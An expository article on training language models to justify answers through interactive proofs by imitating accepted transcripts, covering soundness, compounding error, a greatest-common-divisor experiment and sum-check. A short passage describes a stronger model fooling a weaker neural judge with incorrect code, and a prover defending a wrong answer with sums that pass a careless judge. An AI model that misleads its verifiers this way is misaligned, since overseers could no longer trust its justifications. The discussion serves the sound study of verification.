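# Compounding error when models learn multi-turn justification from demonstrations

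## What does it mean to justify an answer over several turns?

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover, who states an answer and defends it, and a verifier, who asks questions and then accepts or rejects. Theorists devised the idea in the 1980s for a prover with unlimited computing power that the verifier has no reason to trust. More recently, researchers have used language models as provers. A simple way to train a model for this role is to collect records of exchanges in which an earlier prover succeeded, and train the model to write what that prover wrote. The defences in these records are good from start to finish, but a model in use has to continue from its own earlier messages, and sooner or later one of them will contain a mistake that appears in none of the records. How reliable imitation can be under these conditions depends partly on the properties of proofs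 and partly on how models learn, and the fields that study them use different terms for the same exchange.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), a model, called the prover, receives a question and sends an answer. The verifier then sends a query and the prover replies, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds before the verifier accepts or rejects. Each query and reply may depend on everything that came before it. The full record of question, answer, queries and replies is a transcript, and each message from the model is a turn. The verifier is a fixed, hand-written algorithm that must require less computation than an honest prover, because otherwise it could do the whole computation itself without a prover. A person or trained model that decides in the verifier's place, without a proved guarantee, is called a judge.

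### Two graphs and a secret coin

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one turns it into the other. Someone can prove that two graphs are isomorphic in a single message by sending the relabelling. It is harder to prove that they are not. Twenty nodes allow more than two billion billion relabellings, so listing them all and showing that each one fails is impractical. When Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson took up the problem in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), nobody knew of a short written proof that works for every non-isomorphic pair. A verifier also has no known fast way to work out the answer for every pair. *Graph Isomorphism* (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), in a March 2026 revision, still described the problem as having no known polynomial-time algorithm, meaning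 one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

A conversation avoids this problem, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 25* illustrates with a professor who does not trust his graduate students. The students claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. The professor secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the students which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, students with enough computing power can compare the copy with both originals and name the right one every time. If the graphs are isomorphic, the copy could equally well have come from either, so the students can only guess, however much computing power they have.

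For example, the two graphs could be a star and a path, each with four nodes and three lines. In the star, one node has a line to each of the others, while in the path, the nodes form a row. However the professor shuffles the labels, a copy of the star has a node with three neighbours and a copy of the path does not. If both graphs were stars, no one could tell from the shuffled copy which one he chose.

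One right answer proves little, because a bluffing student has a 50% chance of guessing it. The chance of guessing right twice in a row is 25%. The verifier in Goldreich and colleagues' protocol sends m shuffled graphs at once and accepts only if the prover identifies all of them, so it accepts a false claim with probability at most 2<sup>−m</sup>. With twenty graphs, that probability is below one in a million.

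The coin must stay secret because students who could see it would name the right graph every time, and the professor would accept any pair of graphs. If a verifier tosses no coins, the prover can work out all the verifier's questions in advance and write down the entire conversation as a static proof, so the interaction adds nothing. Goldreich and colleagues state that interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier cover exactly NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check quickly. They also report that a verifier that never accepts a false claim is limited to NP. Going further therefore requires allowing some small chance of error. With that allowance, every decision problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof.

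### What the verifier guarantees and what the model must supply

Completeness and soundness are properties of the verifier. Completeness means that some honest prover can get the verifier to accept the correct answer to every question. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept an incorrect answer to any question with probability greater than s, the soundness error. With two shuffled graphs, s is 1/4.

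Soundness applies to every prover, including those with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code, while completeness applies only to one ideal prover, the honest one. If a model learns to imitate the honest prover almost perfectly, completeness still doesn't guarantee that the verifier will accept its answers, even when they are true.

Amit and colleagues therefore add a third quantity, which belongs to the model. Verifiability is the probability that the verifier accepts, when someone draws a question from the usual distribution of inputs, the model answers it, and the model then defends its own answer. It is an average over questions, where completeness and soundness hold for each question separately. It also says something about correctness, although correct answers appear nowhere in its definition. Let b be the verifiability. Then

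b = Pr[accepted and right] + Pr[accepted and wrong]

≤ Pr[right] + s,

and so the model answers correctly with probability at least b − s. A model with verifiability 0.90 before a verifier with soundness error 0.01 is right at least 89% of the time. In his lecture slides, Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, sets the same inequality as an exercise. The converse fails: a model can give the right answer to nearly every question and still be unable to defend many of its answers.

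A user can't tell from a model's 90% test score whether a particular answer is wrong, but running the verifier gives evidence about that answer. The soundness error s bounds the chance that the verifier accepts if the answer is wrong, but not the chance that the answer is wrong if the verifier accepts. Suppose a model gives a right answer and proves it on 1% of questions, and is wrong on all the others. If s = 1/4, up to 24.75% of exchanges could end with the verifier accepting a wrong answer, while only 1% end with it accepting a right one. Repeating the challenges can reduce s to one in a million, and then wrong answers are accepted in fewer than one in a million exchanges.

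### The same exchange as a series of decisions

Learning theory treats the prover's side of a conversation as sequential decision-making. At each step, the model sees a context, everything in the exchange so far, and chooses an action, what it writes next. A policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each context, so a language model is a policy. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in one exchange. A step can be a whole turn or a single token, the word fragment a language model writes at a time. Five replies of 200 tokens each therefore have a horizon of 5 if steps are turns and 1,000 if steps are tokens, and the meaning of any bound that includes H depends on which definition is used.

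Behaviour cloning is supervised training to predict a demonstrator's next action. The demonstrator is whoever produced the transcripts, such as an honest prover, a person or a stronger model. Given a context from a transcript, the learner assigns probabilities to possible next actions. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action, and training reduces the sum of these losses. If the actions are tokens, this is ordinary next-token prediction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains that the context is the state, the token is the action, and writing the token appends it to the context. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) also identifies teacher forcing with behaviour cloning. Teacher forcing is the standard practice of training a text generator to predict each word from the true preceding words instead of the words it generated.

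In a conversation with a verifier, the context also includes the verifier's queries, which the model, as the prover, does not choose. Training on transcripts can handle this by applying the penalty only to the prover's tokens. Amit and colleagues' transcript learning, which trains on accepted exchanges, is closely related to behaviour cloning in this sense.

In every version of this training, the contexts come from the demonstrator, so the training is off-policy, meaning that the learner trains on contexts someone else produced. On-policy training instead uses contexts from rollouts, which are exchanges the learner generated. Covariate shift is the difference between the contexts a model saw in training and the contexts its own turns create.

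### A slip that no transcript contains

Covariate shift is hard to see in the graph example, because the verifier can send all its challenges at once. A counting problem from MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture shows it better. The prover states how many ways of setting a formula's variables to true or false make the formula true. The verifier asks how many of these settings have the first variable false and how many have it true, and checks that the two counts add up to the total. It then asks for the same split on the second variable within each half, and continues until every variable has a value. Finally, it evaluates the formula on each setting and compares the results with the prover's counts. The lecture presents this as a first attempt that fails for large formulas, because the number of counts doubles with every variable. A formula with four variables has only sixteen settings, and the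 procedure works on it without error. If a count is wrong, either its split fails to add up or one of the smaller counts is also wrong, so the verifier catches an error at some level.

Suppose the correct total is nine, with six settings where the first variable is false and three where it is true. The model answers nine, but when the verifier asks for the split, it writes five and four. Every accepted transcript for this formula has six and three at this point, since this verifier accepts only if all the counts are correct. Five and four also add up to nine, so the questioning continues, and the verifier asks the model to split the five. The model will now lose even though its original answer was correct. If it gives the true counts, four and two, it loses at once because they do not add up to five. If it gives three and two, which do add up, at least one count is false and it loses at the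 bottom level.

Under such a strict verifier, the model fails after a single mistake, whatever it writes afterwards. If a rule lets the prover withdraw a pair of counts and restate it before the questioning moves on, the verifier remains sound because it still checks every count that stands at the end. The model can then still succeed by writing that the five should have been six. But the demonstrator never wrote five, so the transcripts contain no example of correcting it. They do contain many examples of splitting the last count into two numbers that add up to it. A model that does this with the five produces a second false count and then has to defend both. This is compounding error, in which one mistake leads to contexts where further mistakes become more likely.

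Models cope with most long exchanges, even though almost none of these appear word for word in a training transcript. A wrong count is a more serious kind of novelty because the right response is to withdraw, while the right response to the nearest thing in training is to split and continue. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) mentions the stock example from robotics, a driving policy that learned from demonstrations and slowly drifts off the road. For text generators, the problem is usually called exposure bias.

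### What a slip costs before a verifier and before a judge

When the verifier is sound, compounding error can lower verifiability, but it cannot raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer above s. Soundness holds for every prover, including one whose errors accumulate over the turns, and training changes the model but not the verifier. The model may therefore give correct answers and fail to prove them. The user sees these failures as rejections and can ask the model to try again. Over k fresh attempts, the chance of ever accepting a wrong answer is at most k times s.

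This protection requires a proof that the verifier is sound for the kind of question being asked. For most of what people ask language models, such as whether a policy is wise or a summary fair, no such verifier exists. A judge decides instead, and nobody has bounded the ways in which judges can be wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study verifiers that are themselves neural networks, which makes them judges in the sense used here. Their running example is a weaker model that questions a stronger one about whether a piece of code meets its specification. If developers train the weaker model for average accuracy, it may be right about most code, but the stronger model may still be able to fool it with some incorrect code. Training against the worst case aims for a low chance of being fooled on any code, which is closer to soundness but doesn't prove that the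 chance is low for every prover.

When a judge checks the justification, a slip can also help a false answer get accepted. Suppose the model starts from a wrong total of ten for the earlier formula with nine solutions. It splits the ten into six and four, and keeps splitting so that everything adds up. The verifier catches the error at the last level, where it evaluates the formula. A tired judge who checks the sums but skips the evaluation finds no inconsistency and accepts the wrong total.

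## How does a model learn to prove from accepted transcripts?

In 2024, Amit and colleagues proposed Transcript Learning, which trains a model to reproduce accepted transcripts token for token. The training therefore includes neither slips, such as the false split into five and four, nor repairs of them. The researchers proved that the method works under certain assumptions and tested it on a small arithmetic problem. The NeurIPS conference published the work in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

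### Where accepted transcripts come from

Transcript Learning needs an honest transcript generator, which takes a question and always returns a full exchange that the verifier accepts. The queries in these exchanges must follow the same distribution as the verifier's real queries. Together, these conditions imply that the generator's answers are correct, because if it sometimes gave a wrong answer, a sound verifier would reject some of the exchanges that followed.

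A set of exchanges that happened to succeed may not meet this definition. If a weak prover defends many wrong answers and a developer keeps only the accepted exchanges, some of those kept can contain wrong answers unless the soundness error is zero. A model that imitates these exchanges learns wrong answers along with right ones.

The obvious source of accepted transcripts is an honest prover. Zhao and Kang (2026), in *Lecture 13*, their notes on a class that Paradise taught at MIT, describe running the honest prover on many questions, storing the exchanges and then discarding the prover. They explain that training a model can still be worthwhile because an honest prover has to handle every possible question, including the hardest, while the model only has to handle typical ones, so it can be cheaper to run once the transcripts and training are paid for. They add that developers very rarely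 use an honest prover in practice, because it is expensive. Developers tend to do a little transcript learning and then switch to reinforcement learning on the model's own accepted exchanges.

The definition of a generator doesn't mention a prover, so the transcripts can come from any source. Sometimes it is easier to build a question and its proof together than to search for a proof afterward. For example, a developer can take a graph, shuffle its labels to make a second, isomorphic graph, and keep the shuffle as the proof that the two are isomorphic. However, questions built this way may differ from the ones users ask, and verifiability is an average over a particular distribution of questions.

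### One update, step by step

A model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. In the formal version of the algorithm they all start at zero, and the learner then repeats four steps.

1. Draw a question and an accepted transcript for it.
2. For each token s that the prover wrote, give the model everything that precedes the token in the transcript, and record the probability α<sub>s</sub> that the model assigns to it. The verifier's queries serve only as context.
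3. Compute the gradient of log α<sub>s</sub>, written ∇log α<sub>s</sub>. This is the direction in which a small change to θ raises log α<sub>s</sub> fastest.
4. Add up these gradients, multiply the sum by the product of all the α<sub>s</sub> and by a small learning rate λ, and add the result to θ:

θ ← θ + λ · (α<sub>1</sub> · α<sub>2</sub> · … · α<sub>n</sub>) · (∇log α<sub>1</sub> + ∇log α<sub>2</sub> + … + ∇log α<sub>n</sub>)

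At the end, the learner outputs the average of all the parameter settings it passed through. Ordinary next-token prediction would use the sum of gradients. The product in front of that sum comes from the quantity the method is meant to maximise.

The learner cannot maximise verifiability directly, because verifiability depends on exchanges the model generates, and the learner has only the demonstrator's. Amit and colleagues therefore maximise a surrogate, the agreement A(θ). This is the probability that the model, given the same queries, writes exactly what the demonstrator wrote, averaged over questions and transcripts. The verifier accepts every transcript from the demonstrator, so it also accepts whenever the model reproduces one. It may accept other exchanges from the model too, so A(θ) is a lower bound on verifiability.

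The two can differ widely. The greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 is 1, and the equation −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1 proves it, as explained below. So does 28 × 46 − 33 × 39 = 1, as do infinitely many other pairs of multipliers. If the transcript contains −11 and 13 but the model writes 28 and −33, the verifier accepts the proof but A does not increase. If the demonstrator chose between these two proofs by tossing a coin, no model could reach an agreement above 1/2 on this question, even though a model that always wrote −11 and 13 would always succeed.

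In an earlier version of the paper, the verifier's randomness caused a similar problem. That version compared two independent runs and counted a match only if both the queries and the replies agreed, so a verifier that chose its queries at random lowered A no matter how good the prover was. The later version compares replies to the same queries.

The gradient of A follows from a short calculation. Let P be the probability that the model reproduces one particular transcript when it faces the same queries. Since the model writes one token at a time,

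P = α<sub>1</sub> · α<sub>2</sub> · … · α<sub>n</sub>, and log P = log α<sub>1</sub> + log α<sub>2</sub> + … + log α<sub>n</sub>.

For any positive function, ∇log P = ∇P / P. Rearranging gives

∇P = P · ∇log P = (α<sub>1</sub> · … · α<sub>n</sub>) · (∇log α<sub>1</sub> + … + ∇log α<sub>n</sub>),

which is the update above without the learning rate. A(θ) is the average of P over questions and transcripts, so the average update points in the direction that raises A fastest. A single transcript gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of that direction.

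### What the product does

The product P scales each update by the model's current chance of reproducing the whole transcript. If the model gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 0.99, then P = 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.05. At 0.9 per token, P is about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a transcript it is still very unlikely to reproduce. If P is 0.9 for one transcript and 0.001 for another, the same sum of gradients produces an update 900 times as large for the first.

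Reducing cross-entropy, the usual loss in next-token prediction, follows the same sum of gradients but doesn't multiply it by the product of token probabilities, so hard transcripts keep their full weight. The difference is greatest at the start of training. A model that chooses evenly among 210 possible tokens has a chance of about 10<sup>−21</sup> of reproducing a nine-token proof, and multiplying an update by that number makes it almost zero.

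Amit and colleagues probably used ordinary cross-entropy in their experiments, although their paper doesn't name the loss. They report training with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and leaving the question and padding out of the loss. Paradise's public code for the paper adapts nanoGPT, a compact GPT implementation that uses cross-entropy by default. If the experiments did use cross-entropy, they tested a different update from the one in the convergence theorem.

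The two updates are still related. Let L be the average of −log P over fresh transcripts, which is the cross-entropy of a whole transcript. The average of P is at least as large as the exponential of the average of log P, a case of Jensen's inequality, so

verifiability ≥ A(θ) ≥ e<sup>−L</sup>.

A model with L = 0.05 therefore has a verifiability of at least 95%. Ordinary next-token prediction also raises a lower bound on verifiability, but the bound is high only if the total loss over the transcript is very small. If the model assigns probability 0.99 to each of 300 tokens, L is about 3 and the bound is only 5%.

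### The convergence theorem

The theorem gives a number of transcripts that is enough for the product-weighted update. Besides sample access to questions and honest transcripts, it assumes the following:

- The agreement A(θ) is differentiable and concave. A concave function never curves upwards, so it has no local peaks below the highest one where the learner could get stuck.
- The model's logits, here the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens, are Lipschitz in θ. When the parameters move by some distance, each log-probability changes by at most B<sub>Lip</sub> times that distance.
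- Some setting θ* whose distance from zero is less than B<sub>Norm</sub> has an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- The prover sends at most C tokens in any exchange.

If the learner then trains on

N ≥ 4 · C² · B<sub>Norm</sub>² · B<sub>Lip</sub>² / ε²

transcripts, with the learning rate λ = B<sub>Norm</sub> / (C · B<sub>Lip</sub> · √N), the expected verifiability of the resulting model is at least 1 − ε.

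The C² in N comes from the size of the updates. Before the learning rate is applied, each update is a probability times a sum of at most C gradients, each of length at most B<sub>Lip</sub>, so its length is at most C · B<sub>Lip</sub>. A standard result on gradient ascent shows that after N such updates, the expected agreement of the average parameter setting is at most B<sub>Norm</sub> · C · B<sub>Lip</sub> / √N below that of θ*. The stated N makes this gap at most ε/2, and θ* itself may fall short of perfect agreement by up to another ε/2.

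If both B constants are 1 and ε is 0.1, nine prover tokens require 32,400 transcripts and 300 tokens require 36 million. The number of rounds has no separate effect, so five replies of 60 tokens require as many transcripts as one reply of 300. Theorists have long looked for proof systems that need little communication, and Amit and colleagues point out that such systems should also be easier to learn.

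The assumption about θ* is a form of realizability. Realizability means that the model class can represent the demonstrator's behaviour, and here it must do so almost exactly. The paper's informal statement requires only that θ* have high verifiability, but the formal theorem requires high agreement, which is stricter. This stricter condition fails for the demonstrator who tosses a coin between two proofs. A developer who has an honest prover can avoid this problem by making the prover always give the same proof in the same situation. Transcripts from several people or several models will usually mix styles of proof, and then no model can have an agreement close to 1.

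Concavity is harder to accept. A concave function that slopes downwards in some direction keeps falling at least as steeply forever, but A is a probability and can't fall below zero. So if A were concave over the whole parameter space, it would be constant, and the model would have nothing to learn. The assumption makes sense only for a limited region that training never leaves.

A toy model shows how small that region can be. It has a single parameter θ and gives each of n demonstrated tokens the probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). Its agreement is p<sup>n</sup>, which is concave in θ only where p is at least n/(n + 1). For 300 tokens, p has to be about 0.9967, and by then the model already reproduces 37% of the transcripts, so the theorem would cover only the later part of training. The logarithm of the agreement is concave everywhere in this toy model, which is one reason to prefer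 cross-entropy. For real networks, neither the agreement nor its logarithm is concave. Amit and colleagues describe their conditions as simplifying assumptions that are common in machine learning theory and help build intuition even where they fail. In his slides, Paradise calls them "necessary", in quotation marks, for reasoning about the convergence of neural networks.

### The guarantee stops at the first departure

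Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't cover exchanges that depart from the demonstrations. An exchange adds to A only if all the prover's tokens match the transcript, so the theorem's guarantee of high verifiability depends on departures being rare. For 95% agreement over 300 tokens, the model can depart from the transcript at only about one token in 5,800.

Under the rule that lets the prover withdraw a pair of counts, a model that has written five and four can still win or lose. Either way, the exchange adds nothing to A, because the model has already departed from the transcript. A model with an agreement of 0.90 could therefore have a verifiability anywhere from 0.90 to 1, depending on what it does in the remaining tenth of exchanges. Transcript Learning doesn't train that behaviour directly, because all its contexts come from the demonstrator.

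So the theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, enough transcripts make errors rare, but not that errors stay small once they occur. The C² in the sample count comes from the length of the updates, not from compounding error, and would appear even if the model could repair every mistake.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

In the experiment, a model has to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. François Charton had already shown that small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn to compute it. Amit and colleagues wanted to know whether such a model could also prove its answer.

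The proof is a pair of integers called Bézout coefficients. The verifier multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results. It accepts if the sum equals the claimed greatest common divisor and that number divides both inputs. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the coefficients are 1 and −1, since 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both inputs must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so its soundness error is zero.

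Accepted transcripts are easy to generate here because the extended Euclidean algorithm, a classical method that also tracks the coefficients, can serve as the honest prover. A script in the public code generates them. The inputs ranged from 1 to 10,000, drawn so that numbers from 10 to 100 came up about as often as numbers from 1,000 to 10,000. The model had 6.3 million parameters and was trained from scratch for 100,000 steps of 1,024 examples each. The dataset held about ten million examples, so training used each one roughly ten times. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

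| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained with Transcript Learning without annotations gave a correct answer but no valid proof on 38.5% of the questions. The verifier would reject nearly 40% of this model's answers, even though almost all of the rejected answers were correct.

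### Why annotations helped

The coefficients are hard to write down directly because they come from a chain of divisions. For 46 and 39, the Euclidean algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeatedly divides the last divisor by the last remainder. At each step it also records the coefficient of 46 when the new remainder is written as a combination of 46 and 39.

| Division | Remainder | Multiple of 46 in the remainder |
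|---|---|---|
| 46 = 1 × 39 + 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 39 = 5 × 7 + 4 | 4 | −5 |
| 7 = 1 × 4 + 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 = 1 × 3 + 1 | 1 | −11 |

The final remainder, 1, is the greatest common divisor. The first coefficient is −11, so the second must be 13. A model trained on plain transcripts has to produce −11 and 13 without writing the intermediate steps. Annotated transcripts include intermediate values from the algorithm before the coefficients, and a model trained on them learns to write these values too. A simple program removes the values before the proof goes to the verifier.

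The annotations come after the answer, so the model outputs a divisor before it writes the working. They can therefore help it prove an answer but not find one within the same exchange. This fits the results, in which verifiability rose by almost 36 percentage points while correctness hardly changed.

Amit and colleagues also varied the number of steps in the annotations from zero to seven, with three training runs for each setting. Longer annotations gave higher verifiability. At every setting, the models proved answers for more pairs than the algorithm can finish in the annotated number of steps, so they had learned more than how to carry out the algorithm for that many steps. The choice of number base mattered less. Across 68 bases, those with more distinct prime factors gave verifiability a few percentage points higher.

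Annotations also show that the theorem's sample count is a poor measure of actual difficulty. In the encoding used for the main runs, an answer with its two coefficients can take as few as nine tokens, and each annotated step adds at least nine more, so seven steps make the model's output about eight times as long. The theorem's C counts only the tokens sent to the verifier, but its proof needs a limit on all the tokens in the update. With the annotations included, the bound requires roughly 64 times as many transcripts. In the experiment, though, the longer output made proving easier to learn, because each token followed more simply from the ones before it.

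### One round and no query

This protocol has a single round, in which the model sends its answer and proof with no questions from the verifier. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn to write a short proof by imitation, but not whether errors compound across turns.

It gives at most weak evidence about errors within a message. A model that writes annotations continues from its own intermediate values, so a wrong value could lead to errors in later ones. With 96.0% of proofs accepted, such errors can't have caused many rejections. But the annotations are removed, so a mistake in the working does no harm as long as the final coefficients are right. In a longer interactive proof, the verifier would already have received the earlier mistake and might base its next query on it.

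It is also unclear whether anyone has since run Transcript Learning over several rounds. In his March 2026 lecture, Paradise presents only the greatest-common-divisor runs as experiments on the method. The later work in his timeline uses reinforcement learning from a verifier's decisions. His open problems include practical models for verifiers that are provably sound, and a single prover that could justify its answers to a whole class of verifiers. So far, each new verifier has needed its own trained prover.

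## Which wrong turns can still be repaired?

Unlike the greatest-common-divisor proof, some exchanges have several turns. In these, the chance of recovering from a mistake depends first on the rules and then on what the model has learned. Some rules let a prover take back a false statement, but under others one wrong message almost always loses the exchange, even for a prover with unlimited computing power. The sum-check protocol, introduced by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in 1992, is this strict, and an example with two variables shows why.

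### A sum checked one variable at a time

In the counting procedure from the MIT lecture, the number of counts doubled with every variable, but sum-check avoids this. The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over all settings of its variables to 0 or 1. Counting a formula's solutions is a special case. Replacing "not a" with 1 − a and "a and b" with ab turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 on every solution and 0 on every other setting, so the sum is the number of solutions.

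Both parties calculate modulo a prime number, here 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, describe the protocol recursively, with each round reducing a claim about n variables to a claim about n − 1:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, t. This is the sum with the first variable left as t and all the others summed over 0 and 1.
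2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's degree is within the limit and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier draws a random number r, the challenge, and sends it to the prover. The first variable now equals r, and the value of the prover's polynomial at r becomes the new claimed total.
4. They do the same for the next variable. When none is left, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial at the random numbers and compares the result with the last claim.

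The function g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3 has values 3, 3, 4 and 6 on the four settings, which total 16. With x left as t, the sum over y is (t + 3) + (3t + 3), so the honest first message is 4t + 6. Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 10, which also add up to 16.

Suppose the challenge is 7. The prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 4 · 7 + 6 = 34. It sends 14t + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 24. If the second challenge is 20, the verifier compares 14 · 20 + 10 with g(7, 20). Both are 290, or 88 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

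The random challenge lets the verifier avoid following both halves of every split. The value of a straight line at r is (1 − r) times its value at 0 plus r times its value at 1. If those values are 6 and 10, the value at r = 7 is −6 · 6 + 7 · 10 = 34. Because the new claim combines both halves, an error in either half will usually make it wrong.

### A slip that passes its first check

Suppose the model still claims the correct total of 16 but sends 6t + 5 as its first message. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 11, which also add up to 16, so the verifier continues.

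| | Honest message | After the slip |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 4t + 6 | 6t + 5 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 6 and 10 | 5 and 11 |
| Claim after challenge 7 | 34 | 47 |
| True sum that remains | 34 | 34 |
| Result of sending 14t + 10 next | passes, since 10 + 24 = 34 | fails, since 10 + 24 ≠ 47 |

As after the false split into five and four, the model now has to defend a false claim. If it returns to honest replies, it loses at once. It can instead write a line that fits the false claim, such as 27t + 10, whose values at t = 0 and t = 1 are 10 and 37, which add up to 47. But this line agrees with the true one, 14t + 10, only at t = 0. At challenge 20 it gives 45, while g(7, 20) is 88, so the verifier rejects.

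Only one first challenge, r = 51, would have made the slip harmless. The model's value at 0 was too low by 1 and its value at 1 too high by 1, so the errors cancel if the mixture gives both halves equal weight, which happens when r is one half. Modulo 101, one half is 51, because 2 · 51 = 102, which leaves remainder 1. Both lines have the value 8 at 51, so a model that returns to honest replies after the slip wins if it gets that challenge, a 1 in 101 chance. With the best possible play, its chance is just under 2%, because the second challenge gives it another 1 in 101 chance.

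The general argument has the same form. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so a wrong polynomial differs from the right one at a random challenge from q numbers with probability at least 1 − d/q, as *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains. When they differ, the rest of the exchange is a smaller sum-check with an incorrect total, as in the soundness proof in *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025). That proof assumes the prover's total was false from the start, but the step is the same when the total was true and the prover's first message was wrong.

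Soundness therefore makes the slip impossible to repair. After challenge 7 the remaining claim is false, and the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whether they come from an honest model that slipped or from a cheat. Better training on what to write next can't raise the model's chance of being accepted above the soundness error of the remaining rounds.

In realistic versions, a prover has almost no chance of recovering from a wrong polynomial by luck. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which language models act as provers. Its sum-check tasks use the prime 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, up to 400 rounds and polynomials of degree at most five. A wrong polynomial is therefore harmless with probability at most 5/(2<sup>61</sup> − 1), about two in a billion billion. Each message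 consists of six coefficients, so the longest exchange contains 2,400 numbers that all have to be right.

### Why the prover can't take a message back

The model could easily detect its slip, because in the second round it would calculate an honest total of 34, while the standing claim is 47. But a rule that let it replace 6t + 5 with 4t + 6 and continue from the same challenge would also let a cheating prover win every time.

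Suppose a prover claims a false total of 20 and already knows that the challenge will be 7. It sends the polynomial 27t + 47. The values at 0 and 1 are 47 and 74, which add up to 121, or 20 modulo 101, so the check passes. At 7 the polynomial equals 34, the true value of the remaining sum. The prover answers honestly from there, and the verifier accepts the false total. To prevent this, Shu and colleagues' verifier draws each challenge only after recording the prover's message.

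The same order protects other kinds of audit. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a company to prove how well a language model performs without revealing its weights. The company first makes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which it can't later change. The auditor then chooses the test data, so the company can't fit the model to the test.

A designer could still allow corrections by having the verifier draw a fresh challenge after each one. Each new challenge would give a cheating prover another small chance to succeed, so the soundness error would grow with the number of challenges. Modulo 101, a few dozen corrections would ruin the guarantee, but with the benchmark's prime, a million corrections would leave the error bound at about two in a trillion. Standard sum-check doesn't allow such corrections, however, and the benchmark ends the session at the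 first rejection. The slip is final because the verifier is sound and the prover can't take back a message.

### When one slip leaves the other challenges alone

In the graph non-isomorphism protocol, a wrong answer about the third shuffled graph leaves the fourth as hard as before. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues similarly contrast repeating a short protocol, where every repetition concerns the same claim, with sum-check, where each round creates a new claim that depends on the earlier messages.

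A single wrong answer can still lose the whole exchange, even if the model could answer every other challenge. Shu and colleagues' version of the graph protocol has 24 challenges, and the model must answer all of them correctly. If it answers each one correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it passes 79% of the time. At 0.9, it passes only 8% of the time.

The protocol for Hamilton cycles tolerates errors slightly better. A Hamilton cycle is a route through a graph that visits every node once and returns to its start. For each of 24 parallel challenges, the prover sends a relabelled copy of the graph. The verifier then tosses a coin for each copy and asks either for the relabelling or for a Hamilton cycle in the copy. Suppose the model leaves one line out of a copy, and the line isn't on its cycle. If the verifier asks for the relabelling, the copy doesn't match and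 the model loses. If it asks for the cycle, the error makes no difference. The model can't correct the copy, but there is an even chance that the verifier won't ask for the relabelling that would expose the error.

A protocol can also be designed to tolerate wrong answers. In another of the benchmark's protocols, the prover must show that a circuit has many possible outputs. The verifier sets 128 random conditions, and for each one the prover looks for an input whose output satisfies it. The verifier accepts if at least 64 answers are right. When the circuit has as many outputs as the protocol requires, each condition has at least an 80% chance of having an answer. A model that finds 90% of the available answers, and whose misses are independent, then fails fewer than once in 200,000 exchanges, even if it can't recover from a mistake.

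### Rules that allow another attempt

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. If a step is invalid, Lean reports the error and its location, and the author can edit the proof and run the check again. Whether the proof passes depends only on its final text, not on earlier failed versions.

A valid step in Lean can also leave a goal that cannot be proved, much like the slip in sum-check. To prove "7 is even or 7 is odd", an author may choose to prove the left half. Lean allows this because a proof that 7 is even would prove the whole statement. But the new goal is false, so no continuation can succeed. The author can repair the proof by deleting that choice and proving "7 is odd" instead. A model can make this repair if it has learned when to abandon a goal, but if it has only learned to continue, it will keep trying to prove that 7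 is even.

Retries are safe here because Lean's check is deterministic. Barring bugs in the checker, a false theorem will never pass, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

Whether a model can retry still depends on who runs the exchange. Shu and colleagues include Lean tasks in their benchmark but accept only one submission for each, so an error in the submitted file is final. A model trained to use error messages would gain nothing from that skill after submission, even though the checker is the same.

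In free argument before a judge, a speaker can withdraw a statement. Suppose a model argues that a program never crashes and says that a certain list is never empty. The judge then finds a case where it is empty. The model can concede the point and still keep its conclusion if it shows that the program handles empty lists. If the conclusion depended on the list having entries, the model has to withdraw the conclusion too.

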